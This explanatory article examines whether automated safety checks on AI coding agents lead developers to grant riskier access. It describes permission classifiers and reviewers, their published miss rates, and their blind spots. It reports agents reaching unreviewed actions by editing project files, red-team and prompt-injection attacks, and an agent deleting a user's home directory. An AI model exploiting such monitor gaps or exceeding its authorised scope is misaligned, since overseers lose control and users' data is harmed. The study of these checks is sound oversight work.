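# Risk compensation when developers adopt automated safety checks for AI systems

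## Automated checks for AI agents and the idea of risk compensation

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by reading files, running commands, calling other software and working from the results. People who set up agents increasingly run automated checks on them. An automated check is software that inspects an agent, its components or its actions and returns a verdict, a score or a block, without a person judging each case. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. Researchers have looked for it in drivers, cyclists and users of preventive drugs. Automated checks could likewise lead people to give an agent more access and freedom than they otherwise would, and the extra risk could cancel the protection.

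Suppose a developer called Ines maintains the booking software of a small hotel chain. She connects a coding agent to the company's source code repository so that it can fix bugs. She downloads an add-on that teaches the agent to work with databases, then runs a security scanner on the whole setup, which finds no problems. Many of the bugs she cares about appear only in the live system that guests use, which the agent cannot yet access. So she has to decide whether to give the agent production credentials, the passwords and keys to that system.

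Ines is a builder, meaning a developer or team that configures an agent and decides what it may do. The credentials would be a capability grant, which is anything a builder gives an agent that widens what it can do. Tools, network access and production access are also capability grants, and so are longer unattended runs. If Ines lets the agent work all night instead of for ten minutes at a time, she has made a capability grant even if she gives it no new credentials.

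### Four kinds of check

Some checks need only the agent's settings. A linter compares configuration files with a list of rules without running anything. The small open-source linter agentlint, for example, collects every file in a project that an agent reads or trusts. It flags text that looks like a secret key, and it assigns high severity to any setting that lets the agent run any shell command. A similar tool, agnix, has 385 rules. Some agent software comes with its own linter, such as the audit command in OpenClaw's *Security CLI*. One mistake OpenClaw warns about is filling in the settings for the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach, but leaving the sandbox switched off. Linters are good at catching this kind of mistake, but they can't predict what the agent will do with permissions the developer meant to give it.

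Her scanner had a different job, to be done before she installed the add-on. The add-on is a skill, which Agent Skills' *What are skills* defines as a folder with a file of instructions for a particular task and, optionally, scripts that the agent can run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard that December. At startup an agent loads only each skill's name and description, and it reads further when a task seems to match. A builder who has read only the description has therefore seen very little of what may later run. Huszcza points out in *Introducing Agent Scan* that one install command can connect an agent to a codebase, system tools or outside services.

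Snyk's *Agent Scan* finds the agents, skills and tool servers on a machine and checks them for security problems. Tool servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Snyk's page for *Evo Agent Scan* reports that 13.4% of skills have at least one critical flaw, including malware, exposed secrets and prompt injection (planted text that hijacks an agent that reads it). Snyk is a security company, so it has an interest in how large the problem appears.

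The oldest safeguard on a running agent is the permission prompt, in which the agent shows the action it proposes and waits for a person to approve it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many requests start approving them without reading them. The 93% figure alone does not prove fatigue, because most of the actions a coding agent proposes are harmless, so an attentive person would accept most of them too.

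A run-time classifier takes over some of this work by judging each proposed action just before the agent executes it, then allowing or blocking it. Claude Code's auto mode and the Auto-review feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both work this way. The main measure of such a check is its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Auto mode's miss rate was 17% on a set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions.

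Dashboards come last in the sequence. A dashboard displays results from many tests together, perhaps with a row for each agent and a green or red cell for each test, but does not inspect the agents itself. If Ines's company had one, a green row for her agent would mean only that it had passed the tests somebody had chosen to run, as of the last time they were run.

### Formal permission and effective freedom

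A builder can loosen control over an agent without changing its access settings. Formal permission is what the settings allow the agent to do, while effective freedom is what the agent does in practice without a person stopping or reviewing it.

In its default mode, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit inside designated folders and run local commands in a sandbox without network access. Anything beyond that needs approval. With Auto-review on, approval requests go to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate as a statement about formal permission, since the editable folders, network setting and protected files stay the same.

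Automated review greatly increases an agent's effective freedom. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked. The agent therefore interrupted a person 3 times instead of 720, which is consistent with the paper's overall figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops. The paper also states openly that the feature expands what Codex can do without human intervention.

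The drop from 720 to 3 is in interruptions, which are an imperfect measure of control. Someone who reads prompts carefully gives up much more control in the switch than someone who clicks "approve" 720 times out of habit, who was not restraining the agent much.

Formal permission and effective freedom can move in opposite directions. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest standing permissions the user had set, such as blanket access to the shell, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. The agent then has fewer formal permissions but stops for human approval less often. Ines could do the reverse by handing over the production credentials and approving every command herself. Researchers who surveyed only settings would classify her as more reckless than the auto mode user.

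### Risk compensation and what it is easily confused with

*Risk-Taking and Rulemaking*, Underhill's 2013 law review article about prescription drugs, uses "risk compensation" to mean a change in risk-taking in response to an intervention, usually a new health or safety technology. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) quotes a traffic researcher discussing the idea in 1949. The modern dispute goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman on the American car safety rules of 1966, which required seat belts and other protective equipment. Using data on road deaths over time, Peltzman concluded that the rules had not changed the overall highway death rate. He found that drivers were less likely to die, but they drove faster and more riskily, nonfatal accidents rose, and part of the burden shifted to pedestrians. *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a booklet from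 the same year, makes the milder claim that drivers took somewhat more risk. Later tests mostly found a smaller response than Peltzman's paper did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his paper "a primitive piece of work" but maintains that critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the effect.

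Ines would be showing risk compensation if a clean scan made her feel better protected and she therefore added the production credentials she would otherwise have withheld. She could do this without being wrong about anything. She may know exactly what the scanner can miss, keep reviewing every change the agent makes, and decide that the remaining danger is worth the bugs the agent will fix.

Substitution is dropping another safeguard, such as human review, because a check is in place. Ines might leave the agent's access alone and stop reading its code changes, on the ground that company policy asks for one security step per release and the scanner now supplies it. Nobody has to feel any safer for this to happen. Anthropic warns against it directly, writing that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. (Underhill uses the same word for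 something else, a switch from one risky behaviour to another that meets a similar need, as when a patient who can no longer overeat after surgery takes up drinking.)

False assurance is the belief that a system is safer than a check's result warrants. A scan with no findings still leaves residual risk, the risk that remains after a check has found nothing, because the scanner can miss problems it checks for and doesn't check for everything. If Ines takes "no findings" to mean "safe", she is under false assurance even if she changes nothing about the agent because she never wanted production access, though her mistake does no damage until she acts on it.

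Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a trusted machine. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper on measuring people's proneness to it, identifies three elements common to its definitions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and failures follow. People are more prone to it when the system is highly reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that it also requires competing demands on attention, because the experiments it reviews found complacency where manual tasks competed with the automated one. Ines could become complacent even if she had kept last year's permissions and knew exactly what her dashboard covers. She is supposed to look at it every morning, but she has two other projects, and a red cell goes unnoticed for nine days.

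*Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* defines moral hazard as a situation in which a person has little or no economic incentive to guard against a risk because the consequences will fall on someone else. If Ines were an outside contractor whose contract capped her liability at one month's fee, she might hand over the hotel's credentials with no scan at all, knowing it to be dangerous, since the guests and the hotel would bear the loss. Underhill treats this kind of carelessness among the insured as a type of risk compensation, triggered by the chance to shift losses to a third party. For automated checks, it is more useful to distinguish the two, because a better-worded scan report might correct a builder's view of the risk but will do little for a builder who already understands the risk and does not expect to bear the loss.

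Several of these will often occur together. A builder who overestimates a scan may therefore grant more access and stop reviewing changes in the same week.

### Measuring the offset

The offset is the share of a check's protective effect that riskier use takes back. Evans gives a formula for roads that carries over easily:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × engineering change

The engineering change is the improvement that would occur if nobody changed their behaviour, and f is the behavioural response. The offset is −f. If f is 0, people have not reacted and the offset is zero. If f is −1, the offset is 100% and the whole improvement is lost. Below −1, the safety measure has made things worse. A positive f means that people became more careful, so the offset is negative.

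Suppose Ines's agent, with its present access, would attempt ten harmful actions a year, each taking one day to repair. She installs a run-time classifier with a miss rate of 20%. If she changes nothing else, two harmful actions get through and the classifier saves eight days of repairs. Instead she starts leaving the agent to run overnight, and harmful attempts rise to 25, of which the classifier misses five. Repairs now take five days a year, five fewer than before she installed the classifier. Riskier use has cancelled three of the eight days she would have saved, so the offset is 3/8, or 37.5%.

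The offset would reach 100% only if she raised her attempts to 50 a year, five times the original number. In general, with a miss rate of m, total exposure can grow by a factor of 1/m before the gain disappears, so a better check leaves more room for looser habits. This assumes the miss rate stays the same in the new setting, which it may not.

Production access can increase the total loss even if the agent misbehaves no more often, because each failure does more damage. Suppose the agent still attempts ten harmful actions, but each one that gets through now results in ten lost days. The two that the classifier misses result in a loss of twenty days, compared with ten in the original arrangement with no classifier. The offset is 225%.

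An offset of 100% doesn't measure what Ines got in exchange, such as the bugs fixed overnight, which may well have been worth it to her. It also doesn't show why she did it. Evans objects to the term "risk compensation" for this reason and prefers "human behavior feedback", because the usual term implies a mechanism when people have observed only a change in outcomes. A builder who grants production access the week after installing a scanner may have felt safer, or she may have planned the grant for months and installed the scanner to prepare for it.

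People disagree about which of these is typical and how much it matters. One view is that builders respond to the protection by using their systems in riskier ways, which cancels much or all of the safety gain. Another is that the checks are meant to allow more autonomy, so a builder who grants more after adopting one is using it as intended. A third is that people do respond to feeling protected, but usually not enough to cancel more than a small part of the benefit.

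## The argument that safer tools invite riskier use

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the most sweeping claim that riskier use cancels a safety gain. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he concluded that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept, which he called their target level of risk.

In Wilde's theory, people regulate risk much as a thermostat regulates temperature. Drivers speed up or slow down until the danger they perceive matches the danger they will accept. They correct their estimate of the danger as they learn of accidents, sometimes after a delay. If engineers widen a road, drivers eventually notice that it is safer, drive faster and return the accident rate to its previous level. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, illustrates the theory with an imaginary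 cigarette half as deadly as today's. Smokers who had limited themselves only for their health would smoke twice as many. On this view, only changing how much risk people will accept, for instance by rewarding accident-free work, lowers the accident rate permanently.

Under this argument, accidents per hour or per person return to their old rate. Accidents per kilometre can still fall, so people may travel much further for the same number of deaths. Once everyone has had time to adjust, the offset is still 100% unless people consistently misjudge the risk. A full offset is hard to believe in Ines's case. To adjust her behaviour based on results, she would have to know roughly how often her agent does damage, and if it does so once in three years, she has almost no evidence.

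Economists don't need to assume that people have a fixed target level of risk, only that they do more of a risky activity when it becomes safer. Peltzman applied this reasoning to car safety rules, which he thought had reduced the harm from an accident. EconLog's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* presents the effect as an application of the law of demand, treating expected harm as the price. That law doesn't determine how large the effect is. When the price of bread halves, people buy more bread, but they spend more on it in total only if they more than double their purchases. Similarly, if a classifier halves the expected damage from each hour that Ines's agent runs unattended, total expected damage rises only if she more than doubles the hours.

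A developer who adopts automated safety checks might well deploy many more AI systems if she deployed very few before. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the extreme case of a world where nobody can build planes that reliably stay in the air. People there would not be dying in crashes all the time, because they would not fly.

### A developer deciding how far to push

The economist Philip Trammell turned this intuition into a small model. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, considers one AI developer and one possible catastrophe. People outside the company do some amount of safety work, S. The developer sees S and then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. C = 0 is the highest level of capability that carries no risk at all. The probability of survival, meaning that the catastrophe does not happen,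 is

P = exp(−C/S)

More capability lowers the probability of survival, P, and more safety work raises it. P depends only on the ratio of capability to safety work, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

If the catastrophe happens, the developer's utility is 0. If it doesn't, the developer's utility is C + k. The constant k is what the developer would still have at C = 0, so it measures how much better the developer considers life without the risky AI than the catastrophe. C is in units of utility, so one more unit of capability is always worth one more unit of utility to the developer, provided everyone survives. Expected utility is therefore

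EU = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the developer's best choice, differentiate with respect to C:

dEU/dC = exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

The exponential is never zero, so the slope is zero only where the bracket is, at C + k = S. The optimum is

C = S − k

Below that point more capability is worth the extra risk to the developer, and above it the risk costs more than the capability adds. If S is no greater than k, the developer stays at C = 0 and survival is certain. If S is greater than k, substituting the optimum into the survival formula gives

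P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S))

With a positive k, the fraction k/S shrinks as S grows, and P falls. More safety work makes the catastrophe more likely.

The table shows how this works for k = 1. The last column holds capability at 1 to show the gain the safety work would have brought if developers had not responded to it.

| Safety work S | Capability C chosen | Survival | Survival if C were held at 1 |
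|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

When S rises from 2 to 4, survival should rise by 17 percentage points but instead falls by 13, an offset of about 178%. The developer has made no mistake by its own standards, because its expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89, whereas keeping C at 1 would have raised it only to 1.56.

Doubling safety work triples capability here because k stays fixed at 1. At S = 2, the developer increases capability until C + k = 2. Doubling S halves the proportional loss of survival from each extra unit of capability, so the developer now continues until C + k = 4. C therefore rises from 1 to 3.

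If k = 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. It sets C equal to S, and the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does. Safety work is fully offset, as in Wilde's theory, but without a target level of risk. If k is negative, safety work improves the odds of survival. With k = −1, raising S from 2 to 4 increases them from 22% to 29%. Trammell considers a positive k typical, since most people would prefer a world without AI to being killed by it.

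This implies that safety work backfires on a developer with a larger k, even though that developer is safer at any given S. It has more to lose, so it holds back more, which keeps C down. New safety work gives it a reason to relax.

The size of the effect depends on the survival curve. Answering a reader, Trammell tries P = 1 − C²/S and finds that with k = 0 survival again stays fixed, this time at two thirds. With k = 1, the same curve gives a milder backfire, in which raising S from 5 to 16 moves C from 1 to 2 and lowers survival from 80% to 75%. The curve P = S/(C + S) doesn't quite give the same results, though Trammell offers it as one that does, because whenever S exceeds k the developer's expected utility keeps rising with C and there is no best choice.

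### What weakens the response

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that more capability always brings the developer more utility, without limit. Suppose instead that capability beyond C = 3 brings no extra utility. With k = 1, survival falls as safety work increases, until the developer reaches that ceiling at S = 4, where survival is 47%. Further safety work no longer leads the developer to add capability, so survival then rises, to 69% at S = 8 and 90% at S = 30.

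Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If planes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight, because reckless flying has little benefit beyond a slightly cheaper ticket.

People respond to safety work only after a delay, and the risk is lower until they do. This delay also makes the response easy to miss. A researcher who sees no change in deployment the month after publishing a safety technique has learned little about its effect over five years.

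Some safety work may help only low-capability systems. Suppose a new technique raises S from 2 to 4, as in the table, but only for systems with C up to 1. A developer that stays at 1 gets the full benefit and an expected utility of 1.56. At any higher C, it would lose that benefit and get at most 1.21, so it stays at 1 and survival rises to 78%. A check on an agent could work similarly if it were reliable inside a sandbox but useless on a live database, provided the builder knew this.

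The developer's beliefs matter too. If it always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − k. At S = 2 and k = 1, survival is 22%, compared with 61% if its beliefs were accurate. This false assurance makes the world much more dangerous, but it does not determine whether additional safety work helps or hurts. That depends on how large the developer believes each improvement to be. Suppose it perceives only the square root of S. When S rises from 4 to 16, it believes that safety work has risen from 2 to 4, so it raises C from 1 to 3, and survival improves from 78% to 83%. If its beliefs were accurate, survival would fall from 47% to 39%.

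Trammell therefore advises people who want to reduce risk to prefer, other things equal, safety work whose benefit others underestimate. He recognizes that this is difficult in practice, because a company has to know about an improvement to use it. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) goes further. In its model, people take more risk than they intend because their judgement of risk is biased, and a regulator can sometimes help them by changing their surroundings in ways commonly perceived as less safe. It would be dangerous for someone who writes scan reports to apply this literally, since a developer who discovers that a tool's warnings are exaggerated may stop reading them.

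Trammell expects riskier use to offset only part of the safety gain in most cases, because of ceilings and delays. He argues only that a rational response can offset more than 100% of the gain, in which case safety work backfires.

### Rivals and bystanders

Trammell's developer has no competitors. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) adds them. A curve shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety, and a breakthrough in safety research raises that curve. A company could then keep its performance unchanged and have a safer system, or it could trade some of that safety for performance and beat its rivals more often.

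According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, competition can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough. The group says small improvements may have no effect on total safety, which starts to rise only when the companies reach a performance boundary, the point past which more performance costs too much to pursue. Companies that never cared about safety are likely to be at the boundary already, so every improvement makes their systems safer. Moderately careful companies are further back and have room to speed up. This is the same odd pattern that k produces in Trammell's model.

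The two accounts differ over offsets above 100%, where a safety improvement raises total risk. In the competitive model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Trammell's larger effects likewise require that safety work helps even the most capable systems and that capability is far from any ceiling. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often such conditions hold.

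Competition also varies in strength. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, and finds that the race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of states, a competitor that lags far behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Two start-ups racing to launch the same product may feel some of this pressure. A hotel chain gains very little by fixing a booking bug a week before its rival, so Ines has less reason to use her scanner's protection to work faster.

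A developer may also take too much risk because her company would bear only part of the damage. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a resulting "dangerous valley". They define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. If alignment is very low, a selfish developer does not deploy the system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very high, the developer deploys the system and society is mostly safe. In between, deployment is safe enough to benefit the developer but still too dangerous to benefit society. An improvement that takes a system from very low alignment into this middle range therefore leaves society worse off.

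The same arithmetic applies to a permission setting. Suppose production access for the agent would be worth 10,000 euros a month to Ines's company, and a breach would cost the company 50,000 euros and its guests another 150,000. The company gains from granting access if the monthly chance of a breach is below 20%, but when the guests' losses are included, the limit is 5%. With no check the chance is 30%, so the company doesn't grant access and no one is harmed. A check that cuts the chance to 10% makes access attractive to the company, but the combined expected cost to the company and its guests is 20,000 euros a month, twice what the access is worth. A better check that cuts the chance to 3% would lower that cost to 6,000 euros, less than the access is worth, although the guests would bear 4,500 euros of it and the company would get all of the benefit.

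This example doesn't depend on anyone misreading a scan. Guest and colleagues assume for the valley that the developer has a reasonably accurate sense of the risk. They treat a false sense of security as a separate problem, to be addressed with better information about a system's flaws. For the valley, they recommend changing who decides, for example through licences that let a regulator block a deployment. In a company, the nearest equivalent would be requiring approval from someone responsible for the guests' data before granting production access.

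### Whether anyone is holding back

All these models assume a developer who would do more if it were safe. A reader commenting on Trammell's post raised the main objection to it, which is that this assumption may not hold for AI. Compensation requires what the reader calls "meaningful restraint", which means people must be giving up a lot because they worry about safety. If AI companies are already going as fast as they can, so that C in the model is at its ceiling, safety work can't speed them up and simply makes them safer.

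Trammell largely agreed about the present. He wrote that developers were not holding back much, since even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, but that this had a good chance of changing. A developer that could build something enormously valuable but very risky would have much more reason to hold back, so there would be more restraint for safety work to remove. He also added to his introduction that he does not know whether the effect is large or small for AI. He was writing in May 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then, so his forecast now matters more than his concession.

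The reader also argued that much safety work informs people about risk instead of reducing it, which bears directly on automated checks. If several developers are holding back, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead, so work that gives them all a similar picture of the risk is useful even where compensation is strong. Trammell welcomed this point, and his post recommends testing AI models as one way to correct developers who think a system is safer than it is.

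Automated checks both reduce risk and inform builders about it, in proportions that vary by tool. A run-time classifier that blocks harmful actions is close to an increase in S. A linter that reports an exposed key doesn't reduce the risk from that key until somebody removes it, but the report may make a builder more careful about the rest of the setup. A clean scan can have the opposite effect, because a builder who suspected that an add-on was dangerous will reasonably worry less after seeing the result.

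### From one catastrophe to many small permissions

Trammell says that nothing in his utility function is specific to existential catastrophe and that it could describe anyone deploying anything. Its form fits Ines's decision. C would be the access she gives the agent, and k would be positive, since she could go back to fixing bugs by hand. But in the model a failure wipes out everything the developer has, including k, whereas if Ines's agent corrupts a table of bookings, she restores a backup and loses a day.

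For repairable losses, the bread example is a better guide than the exponential formula. The booking software has a limited number of bugs, so Ines may run out of useful work for the agent well before exposure increases fivefold, which would cancel the benefit of her classifier. Giving the agent production access is more worrying than running it for longer hours, because access immediately makes every failure more damaging.

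Delays, however, protect a team less than they protect the public from an AI company. A company may need months to respond to better safety techniques by building and releasing a more capable model, but Ines can change a permission in a minute, on the same afternoon as the scan.

Some developers do not weigh safety against usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* discusses models in which a developer does, and adopts the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness they sacrifice. Redwood argues that this model fails when the developer is trying to satisfy somebody else, such as a regulator or its own worried staff. Suppose Ines's company allows an agent to have production credentials once a scanner has passed it. Ines may grant access without feeling any safer, and she will grant the same access whether the scanner is good or poor.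 A poor scanner provides less protection, so the added risk from that access offsets more of its benefit. Strictly speaking, this is not risk compensation, but the effect on the guests is the same.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures can make failures worse even if nobody feels protected by them. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and failures are worse the more powerful the system has become, then a measure that postpones the first failure makes it worse. The paper raises serious difficulties for three replies: that safety might improve faster than danger, that people can limit the damage, and that a wider view of the consequences, including the lessons of failure, may favour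 safety after all. Against the first, for example, it argues that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control gets harder and harder to achieve, while damage requires no precision.

Their argument concerns disasters that kill at least 10,000 people, and they exempt ordinary measures such as sterilising surgical instruments. For a booking system, limiting damage and learning from failure are much better replies, because backups exist and an early mistake in a test database does little harm. Part of the worry still applies, though. If a scanner prevents small failures for a year and Ines adds a little access each quarter, the first failure she sees may involve production credentials. She therefore has reason to practise recovery before granting those credentials, but little reason to uninstall the scanner.

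The models are most useful for identifying which builders might take more risk after a clean scan. A builder who has already given an agent every permission it can use can't grant it more. One who withholds access because it would be of no use to her still has no reason to grant it. The response should be largest in a builder like Ines, who wants the agent in the live system and has kept it out only because she fears what it might do there.

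## The argument that more autonomy is what the checks are for

OpenAI and Anthropic built their run-time classifiers for builders like Ines. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents auto mode as a "middle path" that lets people run longer tasks with fewer interruptions, at less risk than skipping all permission checks. Leaving an agent to run overnight is therefore the intended use.

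Both companies hold that people review agents' actions badly, so a check that permits longer runs can also lower the risk. The argument depends on this claim, because if people reviewed each action well, handing the job to a classifier would make agents more convenient but less safe.

### How approval prompts weaken security

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI describe three ways in which constant requests for approval harm security. Some frustrated users switch Codex to Full Access mode, which runs the agent without a sandbox to isolate it from the rest of the machine. Others keep the sandbox but write very broad exceptions to it. Inside OpenAI, a "sizable minority" had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the protections off. And some users approve commands they don't understand,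 because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, most often in Full Access mode with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review switched on. The model tried to create a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

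On careless approval, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently object when an agent asks about the direction of the work. A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists files.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, also supports this argument, though its sample was not meant to be representative. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. If an agent reads a password file, for example, the finished code may show no trace of it, so careful code review would not reveal it. The survey also asked what would make developers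 grant more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. For these developers, loosening control after adopting a check would be a considered decision.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%, while approval rates for human-written code in the same repositories went down. The paper attributes this to habit under a growing workload. Some reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, that a particular agent's work was sound.

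### Error budgets

Software companies already trade some safety for speed on purpose. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on managing service reliability, explains how the company does this with error budgets. Product managers set a target, for example that 99.999% of queries succeed each quarter. The remaining 0.001% is the budget, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses a fifth of it. While some budget remains, developers can release new versions, each of which might break something. If failures exhaust the budget, releases stop while the team works on testing and resilience.

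Google treats the reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because a service that is far more reliable than its users need could have had more features. Suppose a better test suite halves failures, and developers then release more often until failures return to their earlier level. The extra releases have offset 100% of the improvement, and the system is working as designed. The halt on releases keeps failures from rising much further, though Google notes that the reliability team must have the authority to impose it.

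A builder can copy only part of this. Google counts failures among millions of requests, so it soon knows when a team is exceeding its error budget, whereas Ines would have very few failures to count. Error budgets also suit failures that a company can tolerate in small numbers. Google contrasts a profile picture that fails to load with a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another, which would justify taking the whole service down. A leak of hotel guests' data is much more like the exposed contacts.

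### How the two checks decide

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, so a user who wants to approve each action in an interactive session must now generally choose manual mode. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation from November 2026, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, with exceptions such as protected files. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

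The classifier is a second language model. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and the contents so that instructions planted in them can't reach it. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding.

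The second stage gives up some safety for fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's tests in spring 2026, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

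When a check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user can lift many blocks by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, so permission to "force-push" must also name the branch. Unattended runs have no user to ask. In spring 2026 Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit, but by November it instead withheld the blocked action and let the agent keep working.

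In Codex, Auto-review's second agent judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as reaching a blocked website. OpenAI gives this reviewer a condensed transcript that includes the results of earlier commands, which are left out of the transcript Anthropic's classifier receives. The reviewer can also run read-only checks. It considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage, and it may approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it.

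If the reviewer denies a request, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, end the turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, though the reviewer may deny it again.

### Published miss rates

The companies' own figures come from several different test sets, and both products changed during 2026.

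| Published | Check | Test set | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Auto mode | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's instructions | 17% |
| Spring 2026 | Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| April 2026 | Auto-review | Synthetic over-eager actions | 9.7% |
| April 2026 | Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections to run code or steal data | 0.7% |
| April 2026 | Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, with deletion and tampering included | 9.8% |
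| April 2026 | Auto-review | Hard set of MonitoringBench, scored by whole run | 3.9% |
| August 2026 | Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |

The 17% is about nine misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the misses on deletion and tampering were actions not serious enough to block. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it.

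Auto mode did far worse on deliberately ambiguous work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 operations tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not, and labelled the resulting actions as authorised or not. In April 2026 auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier. When the expected command was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing files in the project directory, which auto mode allows without review. Of the actions that did reach it, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was so different.

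In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the same tasks on newer versions (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), and Codex missed 78 of 84 (93%). Across these two agents and a third, Qwen Code, 132 of 143 unauthorised actions broke only rules that the user had never stated. For instance, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying that it should delete only her own.

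The researchers then ran the same actions through the checks again, with and without a sentence stating the scope. Adding the sentence lowered Claude Code's miss rate from 67% to 8% and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%. Wrongful blocks also fell. Some of Codex's remaining misses were actions that the reviewer had rated as poorly authorised but approved because the damage seemed limited.

The user who made the request would know whose files she meant. If she hands approval to a classifier, this information is lost unless she writes it down. It is unclear whether she would have used that knowledge while clicking through prompts, since neither paper tested people on these tasks.

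### People and classifiers on the same commands

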